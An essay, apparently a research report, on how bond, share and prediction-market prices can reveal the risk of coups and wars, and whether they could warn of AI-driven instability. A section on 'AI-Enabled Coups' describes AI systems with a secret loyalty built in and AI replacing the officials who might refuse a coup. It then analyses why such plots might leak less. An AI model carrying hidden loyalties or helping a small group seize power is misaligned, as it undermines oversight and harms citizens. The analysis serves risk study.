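# Can Asset Prices Forecast Political and Institutional Instability Driven by AI?

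## How a price can contain a political forecast

Investors buy an asset for the payments they expect from it. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, a government bond is a claim on interest and repayment, and an event contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event occurs. Politics affects all of these payments because courts may stop enforcing contracts, a government may refuse to repay its debts, or a regulator may close an industry. An asset's price therefore contains a political forecast, and economists have methods, most of them decades old, for extracting it.

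Those methods can also be applied to AI, which might unsettle politics in four ways. Voters may turn against AI and the politicians who allowed it, a prospect that investors had to weigh after the US midterm elections of November 2026. Governments may suddenly impose rules that wipe out much of a company's value in a day. A small group may use AI to seize power. Or people may slowly lose control of their institutions, with no single date on which it happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that present trends and incentives could cause this even if no single advance in AI is dramatic. The more serious of these possibilities are forms of institutional instability, the sudden or gradual failure of the rules and bodies that govern a country, such as elections, courts, central banks and property rights.

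The price of any asset is the average of its possible future payments, weighted by how likely each one is and by how much investors would value a dollar in that future. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which studies AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, writes this rule as V = E[M × Y]. V is the price, Y is the payment, M is the value today of a dollar in a given future, and E takes the average over the futures that investors think possible.

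Prices reflect both investors' beliefs and their attitudes to risk because of M, the value investors place today on a dollar in each possible future. A dollar means more to people who have just lost a job or a business than to the same people in a boom. Investors therefore pay extra for assets that pay out in bad times, and they demand an extra return, the risk premium, for holding assets that do badly then. Suppose they think a coup has a 10% chance, and they value a dollar after a coup twice as highly as a dollar without one. Interest aside, a contract paying $1 after a coup would then trade at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 cents. The market-implied probability of a coup would be about 18%, nearly double the probability investors believe.

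### The jump at an event

Let q be the market-implied probability of some political event, V1 the value of a share if the event happens and V0 its value if it does not. Before anyone knows the outcome, the share should trade at

q × V1 + (1 − q) × V0.

A company might be worth 100 in ordinary times and 80 under a harsh new law. If q is 25%, the share trades at 95 and falls 15.8% when the law passes. If q is 90%, the share already trades at 82 and falls only 2.4%. The law does the same damage in both cases, but the size of the fall depends on how much of that damage investors had priced in, meaning how much the price reflected before the law passed.

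Investors can also misjudge what the law will do. In the table below, the first and third rows show nearly the same fall, and the second and fourth show the same fall, but the reasons within each pair are quite different.

| Chance investors gave the law | Value they expected under it | Price beforehand | Value once it passes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80 | 95 | 80 | 15.8% |
| 90% | 80 | 82 | 80 | 2.4% |
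| 90% | 95 | 95.5 | 80 | 16.2% |
| 25% | 96.8 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 2.4% |

A large price jump means that investors were surprised by the event, its consequences, or both, and the jump alone isn't enough to tell which. A small jump is also ambiguous, because it could follow a ruinous law that everybody expected or a trivial one that few people expected. Sometimes the better evidence comes when the event fails to happen. If a share would be worth 100 without a bill, it would rise 22% on the day the bill failed if it had fallen to 82, but only about 5% if it had fallen to 95.

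The size of the effect is the change in price divided by (1 − q). In the example, −15 ÷ 0.75 and −2 ÷ 0.1 both give −20. The hard part is estimating q. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) took it from a betting exchange during the 2004 US presidential election, in which George W. Bush beat John Kerry. At about 3 p.m. on election day, leaked exit polls seemed to favour Kerry. Over two hours, the price of a Bush contract fell by about 30 points, and futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, fell about 0.7%. Dividing 0.7 by 0.30 implies that the market was worth 2.3% more under Bush than under Kerry. Between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., as officials counted the votes, Bush's chances rose 65 points and the index rose 1.3%, which implies a gap of 2.0%. This is unusually clean evidence for this kind of study, because two swings in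 opposite directions on the same day gave nearly the same estimate.

Snowberg and his co-authors also worked out what a researcher without the contract might have concluded, using nine plausible pairs of start and end times and three plausible guesses at Bush's prior chances. The 27 estimates ranged from −7.5% to +12.8%, and only one matched the 2.1% from the half-hourly data.

Even with a good estimate of q, the jump between V0 and V1 still includes a risk premium, because both are prices. After a coup, investors may pay less for a country's shares because they now want a higher return for holding them, even if they expect the same profits.

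### The spread on a bond

A bond's yield is the annual return at its current price, and its spread is the extra yield it pays over a safe bond of similar length. Lenders want the spread mainly as compensation for the chance that the borrower will not repay, so as a rough guide

spread ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the money lost.

Suppose a government pays 50 basis points (0.5 percentage points) more interest than a safe borrower, and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default. The implied chance of default is about 0.8% a year (0.5 ÷ 0.6), or roughly 4% over five years. Because a government's default is largely a political decision, this estimate is partly a political forecast.

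The share lenders would lose in a default is a shaky guess. *Interpreting sovereign spreads* (Remolona, Scatigna and Wu, 2007) puts it at 45%, the average of 11 government defaults since 1983. But the losses varied widely. Lenders lost 82% after Russia's default in 1998 and 8% after the Dominican Republic's in 2005. A spread of 50 basis points implies a 0.6% yearly chance of default if lenders would lose 82%, and more than 6% if they would lose 8%.

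The risk premium distorts the reading more, because it is often the larger part of a government's spread, as Remolona and colleagues found. The distortion can be large in corporate bonds too. Hull, Predescu and White found in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that the default probability implied by the price of a seven-year A-rated bond was almost ten times the historical rate.

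The premium changes over time, so dividing every spread by a fixed number such as ten does not reliably remove it. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) compares the cost of insuring the debt of about 500 US companies against default with the losses predicted by a separate statistical model. Per dollar of expected loss, the median premium was 75 cents in March 2005 and $9.70 in January 2009, during the financial crisis. With those premiums, the 50-basis-point spread in the example above, where 60% is lost in a default, implies a yearly chance of default of about 0.5% in 2005 and under 0.1% in 2009. A spread can therefore widen severalfold without anyone changing their opinion of the borrower. The average spread on emerging-market government debt fell from about 1,020 basis points in October 2002 to 170 in December 2006, and it is an open question how much of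 that fall came from safer borrowers and how much from lenders demanding a smaller premium.

### The price of an event contract

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A $1 contract trading at 30 cents looks like a 30% forecast, with no need to estimate V1, V0 or the share lost. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a 2003 project at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for an exchange in geopolitical risk. Some of the proposed contracts were based on indices of civil stability.

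A contract's price matches the probability of an event only under strict conditions, which *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists: traders who are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs, competitive trading, no fees, and enough buyers and sellers. A contract on civil unrest also pays out in bad times, so people may buy it as insurance and push its price above the probability they assign to unrest. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for ordinary political contracts. Stakes are small relative to most traders' wealth, and Snowberg and his co-authors cite earlier work by two of them showing that prices stay close to beliefs under reasonable assumptions about attitudes to risk.

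*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices from 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket with how often the events happened. It found that prices of political contracts were too close to 50 cents at nearly every length of time before the outcome. Political events priced at 70 cents a week before the result happened about 83% of the time. By the same calculation, a price of 10 cents corresponds to about 2%, so low-priced contracts can overstate a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) showed that prices of contracts with distant dates are further distorted because buyers' money is locked up until settlement.

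### Event studies

The standard way to measure a jump is an event study, which compares how far a price moved around a dated event with how it would normally have moved. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the steps. The researcher fixes the event and chooses an event window, the days over which to look for a reaction. Next comes an estimation window, usually a stretch of earlier trading that leaves out the event itself, which shows how the share behaves in ordinary times. The most common model of ordinary behaviour ties the share to the whole market:

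normal return = α + β × market return,

where α and β come from the estimation window. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. If a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and it falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, its normal return was −1.2% and its abnormal return was −3.8%. MacKinlay's own illustration covers 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies, with an event window running from 20 trading days before each announcement to 20 days after, and an estimation window of the 250 trading days before that.

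Political events cause two problems for the method. First, a coup or a change of government affects every share in the country, so subtracting the national market's return also removes part of the effect. Comparing which companies gained or lost relative to others avoids this problem, but it cannot show what happened to the market as a whole. Second, other news can affect prices during the period being measured. The day after the Democrats won the 2006 US congressional elections, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld resigned. Measuring returns over a window that closed before his resignation would suggest that a Democratic House of Representatives cut share prices by more than 2%, while including the resignation would suggest a rise of more than 2%. When Snowberg and colleagues compared the share index through election night with the prices of contracts on which party would control the House,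 they found no detectable effect.

An event study measures how prices react to an event, and a reaction after the news is not a forecast. If shares fall 15% on the morning after a coup, the fall reflects investors' estimate of what the coup will cost and shows that they did not expect it, or expected something milder. Any forecast would be in the price before the news. This is one reason to start the event window early. MacKinlay notes that traders may learn about an announcement beforehand, and returns in the days before it can show whether they did.

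A price move before a political event still needs careful interpretation, because it can come from leaks or from the economy's influence on politics. Snowberg and his co-authors found that comparing the S&P 500 with Bush's chances over the whole 2004 campaign would suggest that he raised the market by as much as 24%, when the true effect was about 2%. A healthy economy was raising both share prices and his chances of re-election. They focused on election night because the votes had already been cast, so share prices could no longer affect the result.

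### Why prices might be right, and what stops traders correcting them

The case for trusting prices is that traders can profit by correcting wrong ones. If a share trades at 95 and a well-informed trader can see that it will soon be worth 80, she can borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later at the lower price. Her selling, and that of others who know the same thing, pushes the price down towards 80. With thousands of traders doing this, the price should reflect all the available information, an idea known as the efficient-market hypothesis. The argument is strong for large markets, where traders could make a fortune from a mistake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use it in their argument from low interest rates, reasoning that a wrong interest rate would make every asset price wrong and let traders make "a lot of money" by correcting it.

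*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why a mispricing may persist. Arbitrage corrects one by buying the cheap asset and selling the expensive one. In the paper's example, a German government bond future costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, puts up DM6,500 in deposits and waits for the prices to meet. If the Frankfurt price first climbs to DM250,000, the wider gap makes the trade more attractive, but the trader immediately owes DM5,000. If he cannot raise the money, he has to close the position at a loss, even though he was right about the mispricing.

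Most traders who could correct prices manage other people's money, which makes the problem worse. Clients who cannot follow the strategy see only the loss and cannot tell bad luck from a bad manager. It is sensible for them to withdraw money, but they do so exactly when the opportunity is largest. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, if clients' sensitivity to losses is 1, the fund shrinks only by what it lost, while at 3 a 10% loss shrinks the fund by 30%. Managers who foresee these withdrawals bet less in the first place. *Slow Moving Capital* reports similar evidence that losses among a fairly small set of specialised traders left prices away from their proper values. Lecture notes by Franzoni (2026) cite a study in which mispricings took 236 days on average to close, with a range from one day to 2,796. They also mention that borrowing shares in the company Palm to sell them cost about 30%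 a year.

Slow political change is hard for such traders to bet on. A bet on an election ends soon because the election has a date. A trader who expects a country's courts to decay over fifteen years has to hold the position through every good year, paying for it and explaining it to clients the whole time. Most of the evidence that prices are efficient comes from questions that resolve quickly, so it may not apply to forecasts like this one.

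A trader can also bet correctly and still not be paid. Chow and his co-authors point out that AI that escaped human control could make all shares worthless, and that a government might seize the profits of a company that built a transformative system. A trader who foresaw either could sell shares short, but she would need someone able to pay her and a court willing to enforce the debt. In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to spend the winnings, so M is zero. Andrews and Farboodi show that comparing the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date reveals nothing about how likely extinction is.

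### What to ask of a price

Whether a price predicted a political event depends on whether investors had priced in its probability, whether they had priced in its consequences, and how early they did so. Investors may expect an event for months and badly misjudge its effects, or fail to anticipate it and then price the damage correctly within minutes.

The best evidence of an event's probability is a contract on the event itself. If no such contract exists, one can look at the spread beforehand or at the rebound when a feared event did not happen. Evidence about the consequences comes from how the price moved after its first jump. If investors judged V1 well, later news should move the price up about as often as down, and a long slide or a full recovery in the following weeks suggests that they misjudged it. A price that moves months before a coup gives a government or a company time to act,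 but one that moves an hour before probably reflects a leak and comes too late to be useful. A slow-moving risk builds over years and has no arrival date, so there is no jump to measure, and the only evidence is the level of long-term spreads and how it changes from year to year.

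## Coups and share prices

Plotters need secrecy, so investors are less likely to foresee a coup than an election or a new law. During the Cold War, though, some shares rose within days of secret decisions to overthrow foreign governments, weeks or months before anyone outside the plot was supposed to know. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu measured those rises in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, using since-declassified CIA records.

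### Five Cold War plots

The three economists looked for CIA attempts to replace a government that had taken property from a company with traded shares, where the planning papers were public. Five countries qualified. In Iran, Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh had nationalised the oil fields and refinery of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP. In Guatemala, President Jacobo Arbenz's land reform had taken about 400,000 acres from United Fruit, a US banana company. In Congo, Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba refused to let the copper province of Katanga secede, which threatened the mines of the Belgian company Union Minière. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Salvador Allende in Chile had nationalised the property of several US companies.

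Dube and colleagues used timelines from the CIA's histories, a US Senate inquiry into Chile and a history of the Congo crisis to learn when each plot became official policy. They counted a date if the head of a government, ministry or intelligence agency approved a coup that day, or if officials set aside $1 million or more for one. They found 22 dates, including five on which officials halted or scaled back a plot, and they counted the day of Lumumba's killing, which stayed secret for almost a month. In Guatemala, the CIA's director approved a first plan on 18 August 1952 and halted it on 8 October after signs of a leak. His successor, Allen Dulles, approved a second plan on 9 December 1953. President Eisenhower gave it full approval on 19 April 1954, and the invasion began on 19 June.

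A coup mattered far more to some companies than to others. Each company's exposure is the value of its property at stake divided by its market value before the hostile government took office. United Fruit had about $78 million at stake in Guatemala and a market value of $531 million, so its exposure was about 15%. These figures are rough because Anglo-Iranian's relies on the compensation the company demanded, and United Fruit's includes railways that Arbenz threatened but never took. If the property values are too high, the price reactions estimated below are too low.

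| Country | Companies and their exposure | Secret dates | Abnormal return over 4 days, at 100% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | Anglo-Iranian Oil (31%) | 3 | 7.4% |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | United Fruit (15%) | 4 | 16.5% |
| Congo, 1960–61 | Union Minière (34%) | 5 | 22.7% |
| Cuba, 1960–62 | 11 companies, from Continental Can (1%) to American Sugar Refining (95%) | 6 | −1.4% |
| Chile, 1970–73 | 6 companies, from Bethlehem Steel (3%) to Anaconda (67%) | 4 | 1.7% |

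Averaged over the five countries, a company with all its assets at stake would have gained 9.4% in the four trading days starting with a coup's authorization, and 13.4% in 16 days. Real companies had only part of their assets at stake and gained proportionally less. United Fruit gained about 2.4% over four days, Anglo-Iranian 2.3% and Union Minière 7.6%. The gains in Chile and the loss in Cuba were too small to distinguish from zero.

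Several checks suggest that the secret decisions caused the rises. When officials called off or scaled back a plot, a fully exposed company's shares lost 11.7% in four days. Dube and colleagues also dropped every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader. This removed more than two thirds of the data, and the average gain in the rest was 12.5%. Similar companies in the same industries showed no reaction. The exposed companies also showed none when the researchers moved the dates by five or more days in either direction.

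Nobody has identified the traders, but the plans could have leaked through many ties between companies and officials. According to Dube and colleagues, Dulles had once sat on United Fruit's board. The Belgian minister who helped plan Lumumba's removal was the nephew of a Union Minière administrator. ITT, a telephone company with a former CIA director on its board, offered the agency $1 million to overthrow Allende.

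### How far to trust the result

Cuba is a check on the method. It had more secret dates and more exposed companies than any other country, so if the method produced gains by itself, they should have appeared there, but they did not. Dube and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961 had leaked so widely that a secret approval was no longer news. President Kennedy complained that Castro could learn all he needed from the newspapers. The other is that traders expected the invasion to fail, as it did. Some traders evidently had hopes for it, because shares in Cuban American Sugar jumped from about $19 to nearly $24 that week and then fell back to under $20. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right, and the check would be more convincing if the researchers could show that traders ignored the approvals for one of these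 reasons rather than a third.

The sample is also small, with only 22 events, and in three of the five countries they concern a single company. Standard statistical tests assume far more data, so Dube and colleagues built tests for small samples, ranking each four-day return against returns from a period before the trouble began. Eighteen of the 22 were above the median. Chance alone would put about 11 there, and the probability of 18 or more is roughly 1 in 300. But the US government took part in all five cases and later released the papers, and leaks may have been rarer in other countries' plots.

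Dube and colleagues also asked how much of the total gain came before the coup. They compounded the 13-day gains from each authorization and compared this with the rise on the first day of the new government. Across the four successful coups, authorizations accounted for more than three quarters of the gain, ranging from 55% in Chile to 87% in Iran. This estimate is the least secure in the study, because the calculation treats every authorization in a country as equally valuable and, in Chile, relies on gains that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Guatemala it also leaves out the days of the coup itself, when United Fruit's shares fell because the first junta did not support returning its land. Still, even a share of one half would mean that an event study of the coup alone misses much of what the coup was worth to these companies.

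The secret had reached United Fruit's share price, but Arbenz, like any observer at the time, probably could not have detected it there. The price typically moved by about 1.2% a day, or about 2.3% over four days, so a four-day gain of 2.4% would occur by chance around nine times a year. Dube and colleagues could detect the signal because they knew the dates and could average across 22 of them.

### Coups that no company had planned for

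Most coups have no foreign sponsor with ties to company directors, and in those cases share prices have mostly moved afterwards. The most detailed example is from Peru. On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, a few hours before it was due to vote on removing him. His legal adviser had spent six hours with him the day before and had heard nothing about it.

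*The Real-Time Impact of Political Risk on Market Valuations* (Micozzi, Navia and colleagues, 2024) matches minute-by-minute prices of an index of Peruvian shares with the time stamps on local news outlets' tweets. President Castillo started speaking at about 11:42 a.m. and announced the dissolution of Congress at about 11:48. A statistical test places the break in prices at 11:55, and by 1:02 p.m. the index had fallen 3.95% from its level just before the speech. At about that time, a radio network reported that the armed forces would not support Castillo. Within minutes, the chief justice, the attorney general and the head of the police condemned the coup. The index rose 4.2% by 1:58 p.m., around the time police arrested him.

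Investors did not anticipate the coup, but they reacted within minutes and judged well when it was failing. The index ended the day down just 0.96%, so closing prices alone would not reveal the episode. Peruvian companies' shares swung more than those of foreign companies operating there, especially in domestic mining, where a company cannot move its assets out of a government's reach. Micozzi and colleagues contrast this reaction with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when the S&P 500 barely moved, and conclude that investors saw no real threat to American political stability. Investors may equally have thought that the attack threatened democracy but not profits.

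The wider record is similar to Peru's. Across about a dozen successful coups in countries with daily share data, abnormal returns in the 20 trading days before the coup were too small to distinguish from zero. On the first trading day afterwards, the national index fell by an average of 2.1%.

That average includes coups and other sudden changes that investors welcomed. When leaders resigned under pressure from protests, scandals or military defeat, share prices rose by about 4% on the day and by about 12% over 20 trading days. Shares in the Philippines gained about 13% when Ferdinand Marcos gave up power in February 1986, after an election marked by fraud. Argentine shares rose after a coup in 1971, when the new military ruler replaced a strongly protectionist government and promised free elections. On average, shifts towards democracy raised share prices and shifts towards authoritarian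 rule lowered them. But there were only five shifts towards democracy, and most of their average gain came from the Philippines.

### When shares rise as a democracy ends

Shareholders sometimes expect larger profits under a dictator. On the evening of 11 April 2002, plotters removed Venezuela's elected left-wing president, Hugo Chávez, and replaced him with a business leader. The next day the share index had an abnormal return of about +10%. Chávez returned to office two days after his removal, and on the following trading day the abnormal return was −8%. The index had almost no abnormal movement in the ten days before the coup.

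Share prices moved more in Chile. Girardi and Bowles (2018), in *Institution shocks and economic outcomes*, collected daily prices from the Santiago stock exchange. On the first trading day after Allende's election in September 1970, the index fell 22%, and by the end of the month it had lost nearly half its value. In polls from July and August, about 30% of those with an opinion had expected him to win, but only about 15% of people in well-off households had. After the coup of 11 September 1973, which began General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, the index rose about 80% on the first day of trading.

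Investors had not priced in the coup. Many people expected an attempt, but one had already failed earlier that year, and investors seem to have doubted that the next would succeed. They could easily judge what a successful coup would mean for them. Girardi and Bowles found that expectations about economic growth or wages did not help explain which shares moved most. The shares that fell furthest in 1970 were also not the ones that gained most in 1973. The simplest explanation is that Allende's government threatened private ownership in general and the coup removed the threat. Simon DeDeo, a researcher who commented on the study for the Santa Fe Institute, said the old listings showed the elite's "taste for dictatorship".

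Companies tied to the new rulers can gain even more than the rest of the market. Girardi and Bowles cite Ferguson and Voth, who found that German companies with links to the Nazi party outperformed the market by 5–8% after Hitler came to power. Share prices in Santiago rose after the coup in September 1973, so an official watching them for signs of danger to democracy would have been misled.

One way around the problem is to ignore direction and measure volatility, the size of price swings either way. *Political shocks and asset prices* (Carnahan and Saiegh, 2021) found that in Argentina from 1967 to 2020, volatility measured in dollars roughly doubled after coups, presidential resignations and a president's death in office. No other type of political event in the study raised it as much. But the study compared the last trading day before the news with the first one after it, so it does not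 show whether volatility rises beforehand, for instance through higher prices for options, which give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price.

### Someone who knows, and something to trade

Share prices moved in anticipation of the Cold War coups because people who knew of the plans could trade on them or tell someone who could, and because the value of some shares depended heavily on the outcome. In Peru, almost nobody seems to have known of the coup beforehand, so there was little inside information to trade on. In Chile, many local shares would gain from a coup, but the information that reached traders did not raise their prices far enough in advance.

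Even when both conditions hold, the price may give no useful warning. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. ABC News' *DOJ arrests soldier who made $400,000 betting on Maduro's removal* (2026) identifies the accused as Gannon Ken Van Dyke, who helped with the operation. He went on trial in December 2026 over bets on the prediction market Polymarket. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* quotes prosecutors as saying that markets gave the events low odds when he bet. If the charges are true, someone who knew about the raid traded on the right contract, and the price still did not reveal it.

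A trader with secret information wants to buy quietly and stop before others notice, because his profit shrinks as the price rises. A winning $1 contract pays ten times its cost if bought at 10 cents, but only about 1.1 times if bought at 90 cents. The Cold War returns fit this behaviour, since the average gain grew from 4.4% on the day of an authorization to 13.4% after 16 days. Trading volume also rose after the secret decisions, even in Chile, where prices barely responded. Volume may therefore be a better sign of a leak than price, although it can't be used to tell what the traders know.

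By contrast, public events had already pushed up the price of Venezuela's government bonds before the raid. The bonds rose in 2025 as President Trump increased the pressure on Maduro. Reuters' *Venezuela’s default-stricken government bonds surge after US capture of Maduro* (2026) reports that their price had already roughly doubled when the capture added as much as 20% more. Weeks before the capture, Citigroup analysts had predicted gains of up to 60% if someone replaced Maduro, according to Bloomberg's *With Maduro Out, Wall Street Chases After Venezuela’s Riches* (2026).

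If the bonds' price before the raid is set at 100, their value with Maduro secure in office at 50, and their value without him at 160, the market-implied probability of his removal is (100 − 50) ÷ (160 − 50), or about 45%. Other news also moved the bonds, so the number is only illustrative, but investors clearly saw a substantial chance that he would go at some point, though they did not know when. Semafor noted that Barclays downgraded the bonds on the Saturday of his capture, judging his departure unlikely, and reversed the downgrade on Monday.

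### A coup that needs fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025) that AI could remove the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate in a coup. Plotters have always needed their help, and Castillo's attempt collapsed when they refused. Their refusal would matter less if AI systems could do their work. Davidson also discusses the idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

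The report describes several routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or attack computer networks.

The people who can stop a coup by refusing to take part are largely the same people who can leak it. The plot against Arbenz involved two presidents' administrations, the CIA, exiled soldiers and officials with ties to United Fruit. A plot run mostly by AI systems could involve only a handful of executives or engineers, and they would have little reason to trade. Buying shares or options would risk exposing them, for a profit that is trivial compared with control of a country. A junior participant such as a soldier may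 well be tempted by $400,000, but this kind of plot needs few junior participants.

Leaks seem most likely when the plotter is a head of state, because he would have to buy the systems, dismiss or bypass officials, and weaken the rules constraining him. Contractors, civil servants and legislators would see parts of this. But each would know only that the government was buying a lot of AI, and those purchases would give traders a reason to bid up the supplier's shares that had nothing to do with a coup. An engineer at an AI company who found signs of a hidden loyalty in a system would know something more specific, but she might not be able to tell a plot from a training fault.

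Suppose that someone does know a coup is coming and wants to trade on it. The obvious asset is a share in the AI company whose systems the plotters would use, but it is unclear whether to buy or sell. The company might become the new ruler's favoured supplier, as some Nazi-connected companies did, or the ruler might seize it. If the share is worth 100 without a coup, and is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing after one, its expected value after a coup is still 100. Leaving the risk premium aside, the trader would have no reason to buy or sell, and the share price would not reflect what she knew. She could instead buy options that pay out on a large move in either direction, so option prices would be the better place to look for a warning.

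If the company's leaders seized power, outside shareholders would depend on people who no longer had to answer to a court. Chile's investors did well after 1973 partly because the dictatorship was friendly to business. A ruler whose AI systems did most of the work would need investors' cooperation less, and might have less reason to respect their property. The effect on rival AI companies seems easier to predict. Their shares should fall, since a group that had just seized power with AI would be unlikely to want competitors to have it too, but they would also fall after a harsh regulation or a competitor's better product.

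The location of the exchange also matters. The Cold War traders bought shares in New York, London and Antwerp on news about Tehran, Guatemala City and Katanga, so the coups did not threaten the courts and exchanges they relied on to be paid. A coup in the United States would put the largest share market under the plotters' control. Santiago's exchange reopened within a week in 1973 and shareholders kept their gains, but the new government favoured them. Someone who had bet against the plotters might never be paid.

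Another problem is that the signal is small. If investors saw a 5% chance of a coup that would cost a company half its value, its shares would trade only 2.5% lower, which is about as hard to spot as the four-day rise in United Fruit.

A contract that pays out if a coup happens would avoid the question of whether a coup should raise or lower a share price, but someone would still have to declare that a coup had taken place. That was easy in Maduro's case because he was in US custody. If officials were acting on the advice of AI systems with a hidden loyalty, the exchange might have no event to settle on until someone discovered that loyalty.

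## Wars and government bonds

Most wars follow a public quarrel that lasts weeks or years, so investors have time to think about them, whereas plotters can keep a coup secret until the day it happens. Government bonds are the main asset to watch because a war makes a government borrow heavily, shrinks the economy it taxes and often brings inflation, and a defeated government may never repay. Bond price records go back two centuries, so researchers have many wars to study.

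### July 1914

London had the world's largest bond market in 1914, and its investors had long known that a European war would cost them heavily. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005) quotes an 1885 article in *The Economist* predicting that war would force governments to borrow, drain gold from London and push the Berlin and Paris exchanges into crisis. For Russia, the article said, war would mean "little else than bankruptcy, possibly accompanied by revolution". In 1899, the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately cut the prices of securities by 25 to 50%.

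Investors nevertheless became calmer as the war approached. In the journal version of his study, Ferguson (2006) found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the last decade before the war barely affected them. Investors had stopped expecting trouble among the great powers, but they still responded to political trouble elsewhere. *Bloodshed or Reforms*, by Mauro, Sussman and Yafeh, found that news of war and political violence moved the spreads of emerging markets between 1870 and 1913.

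*Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) gives weekly bond yields for the last two months of peace before the First World War. A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austrian throne, on 28 June 1914, and Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July.

| Government bond yield, % | 26 June | 10 July | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
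| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Britain's bond yield fell by 4 basis points between the days just before the assassination and three weeks after it. If investors had accepted the low end of Bloch's range and thought that the assassination made a European war 10 percentage points more likely, British bonds should have lost about 2.5% of their price, which would have raised the yield by 8 or 9 basis points.

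Austria is a partial exception. Its bond yield rose 29 basis points in the week to 17 July, several days before the government sent Serbia an ultimatum that ministers had been preparing in secret. The rise could reflect a leak like the ones that moved United Fruit's shares. But the evidence is thin, because the same yield had risen 11 points in a single week in early June, before Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated. Even if investors did learn of a coming war between Austria and Serbia from a leak, they did not infer that a European war would follow.

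Ferguson offers two explanations for the calm. The first is that money was plentiful. Mines were producing more gold, banks were lending more against their reserves, and savings banks were drawing in the savings of people who had never invested before. This held bond prices up regardless of politics, so investors may have feared war but demanded less compensation for the risk. The second is that investors knew a great war was possible but could not estimate its probability, so they assumed the future would look like the present. In that case, bond spreads contained no forecast of war.

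A third possibility is that the price was about right. Ferguson argues that the war was not very likely beforehand, despite what historians have since said about its deep causes. The earlier crises had ended without a war between the great powers, and a trader who sold bonds during each of them would probably have lost money.

Bond prices after the fighting began are harder to defend. By the end of 1914, British government bonds had fallen 9%, French bonds 13% and Austrian bonds 23%. Russian bonds had fallen only 8.8%, slightly less than British ones, and about three years later the Bolsheviks stopped paying them. An investor who held British government bonds throughout had lost 46% after inflation by 1920, far more than the average real loss of about 14% that Columbia Business School reports for US and British government bonds in the first four years of a war. Many financiers had expected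 a short war, so they misjudged its consequences as well as its likelihood.

### Two centuries of wars

*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) examines whether 1914 was unusual. It uses government bond yields, which rise when lenders see more danger, to estimate the risk of war that contemporaries perceived before interstate and civil wars from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk until the war began and were then surprised. They were no better at judging it in recent decades than in the early nineteenth century, and wars involving democracies surprised them most.

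Investors did better at anticipating the Second World War. According to Ferguson, German bonds began losing value in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935, before German troops re-entered the Rhineland. The Depression makes these prices hard to interpret, because many governments were defaulting or blocking payments abroad for reasons unrelated to war. The evidence from the Nordic countries is easier to interpret. Historians had concluded that few people there saw the danger growing between 1938 and early 1940, but Frey (2007) found sudden changes in bond yields around the main events leading to war, which suggests that lenders saw it.

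Ferguson's explanation is that investors in the 1930s remembered 1914 and sold the assets that had done badly then. He suggests, more tentatively, that such lessons stop affecting behaviour after about 25 years. Investors today have no earlier case of political trouble caused by AI to remember, so they are closer to the position of investors in 1914 than in 1938.

### Why a fall at the outbreak proves little

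Suppose that 100 governments each face a 10% chance of war this year, and that each government's bond will be worth 100 in peace and 80 in war. Without a risk premium, each bond trades at 98. Ten of the countries go to war and their bonds fall to 80, while the other 90 stay at peace and their bonds rise to 100. The ten losses of 18 points cancel the 90 gains of 2, so investors had priced the risk correctly. But a researcher who looked only at the countries that went to war would find ten sharp falls and might conclude that investors had underestimated the danger every time.

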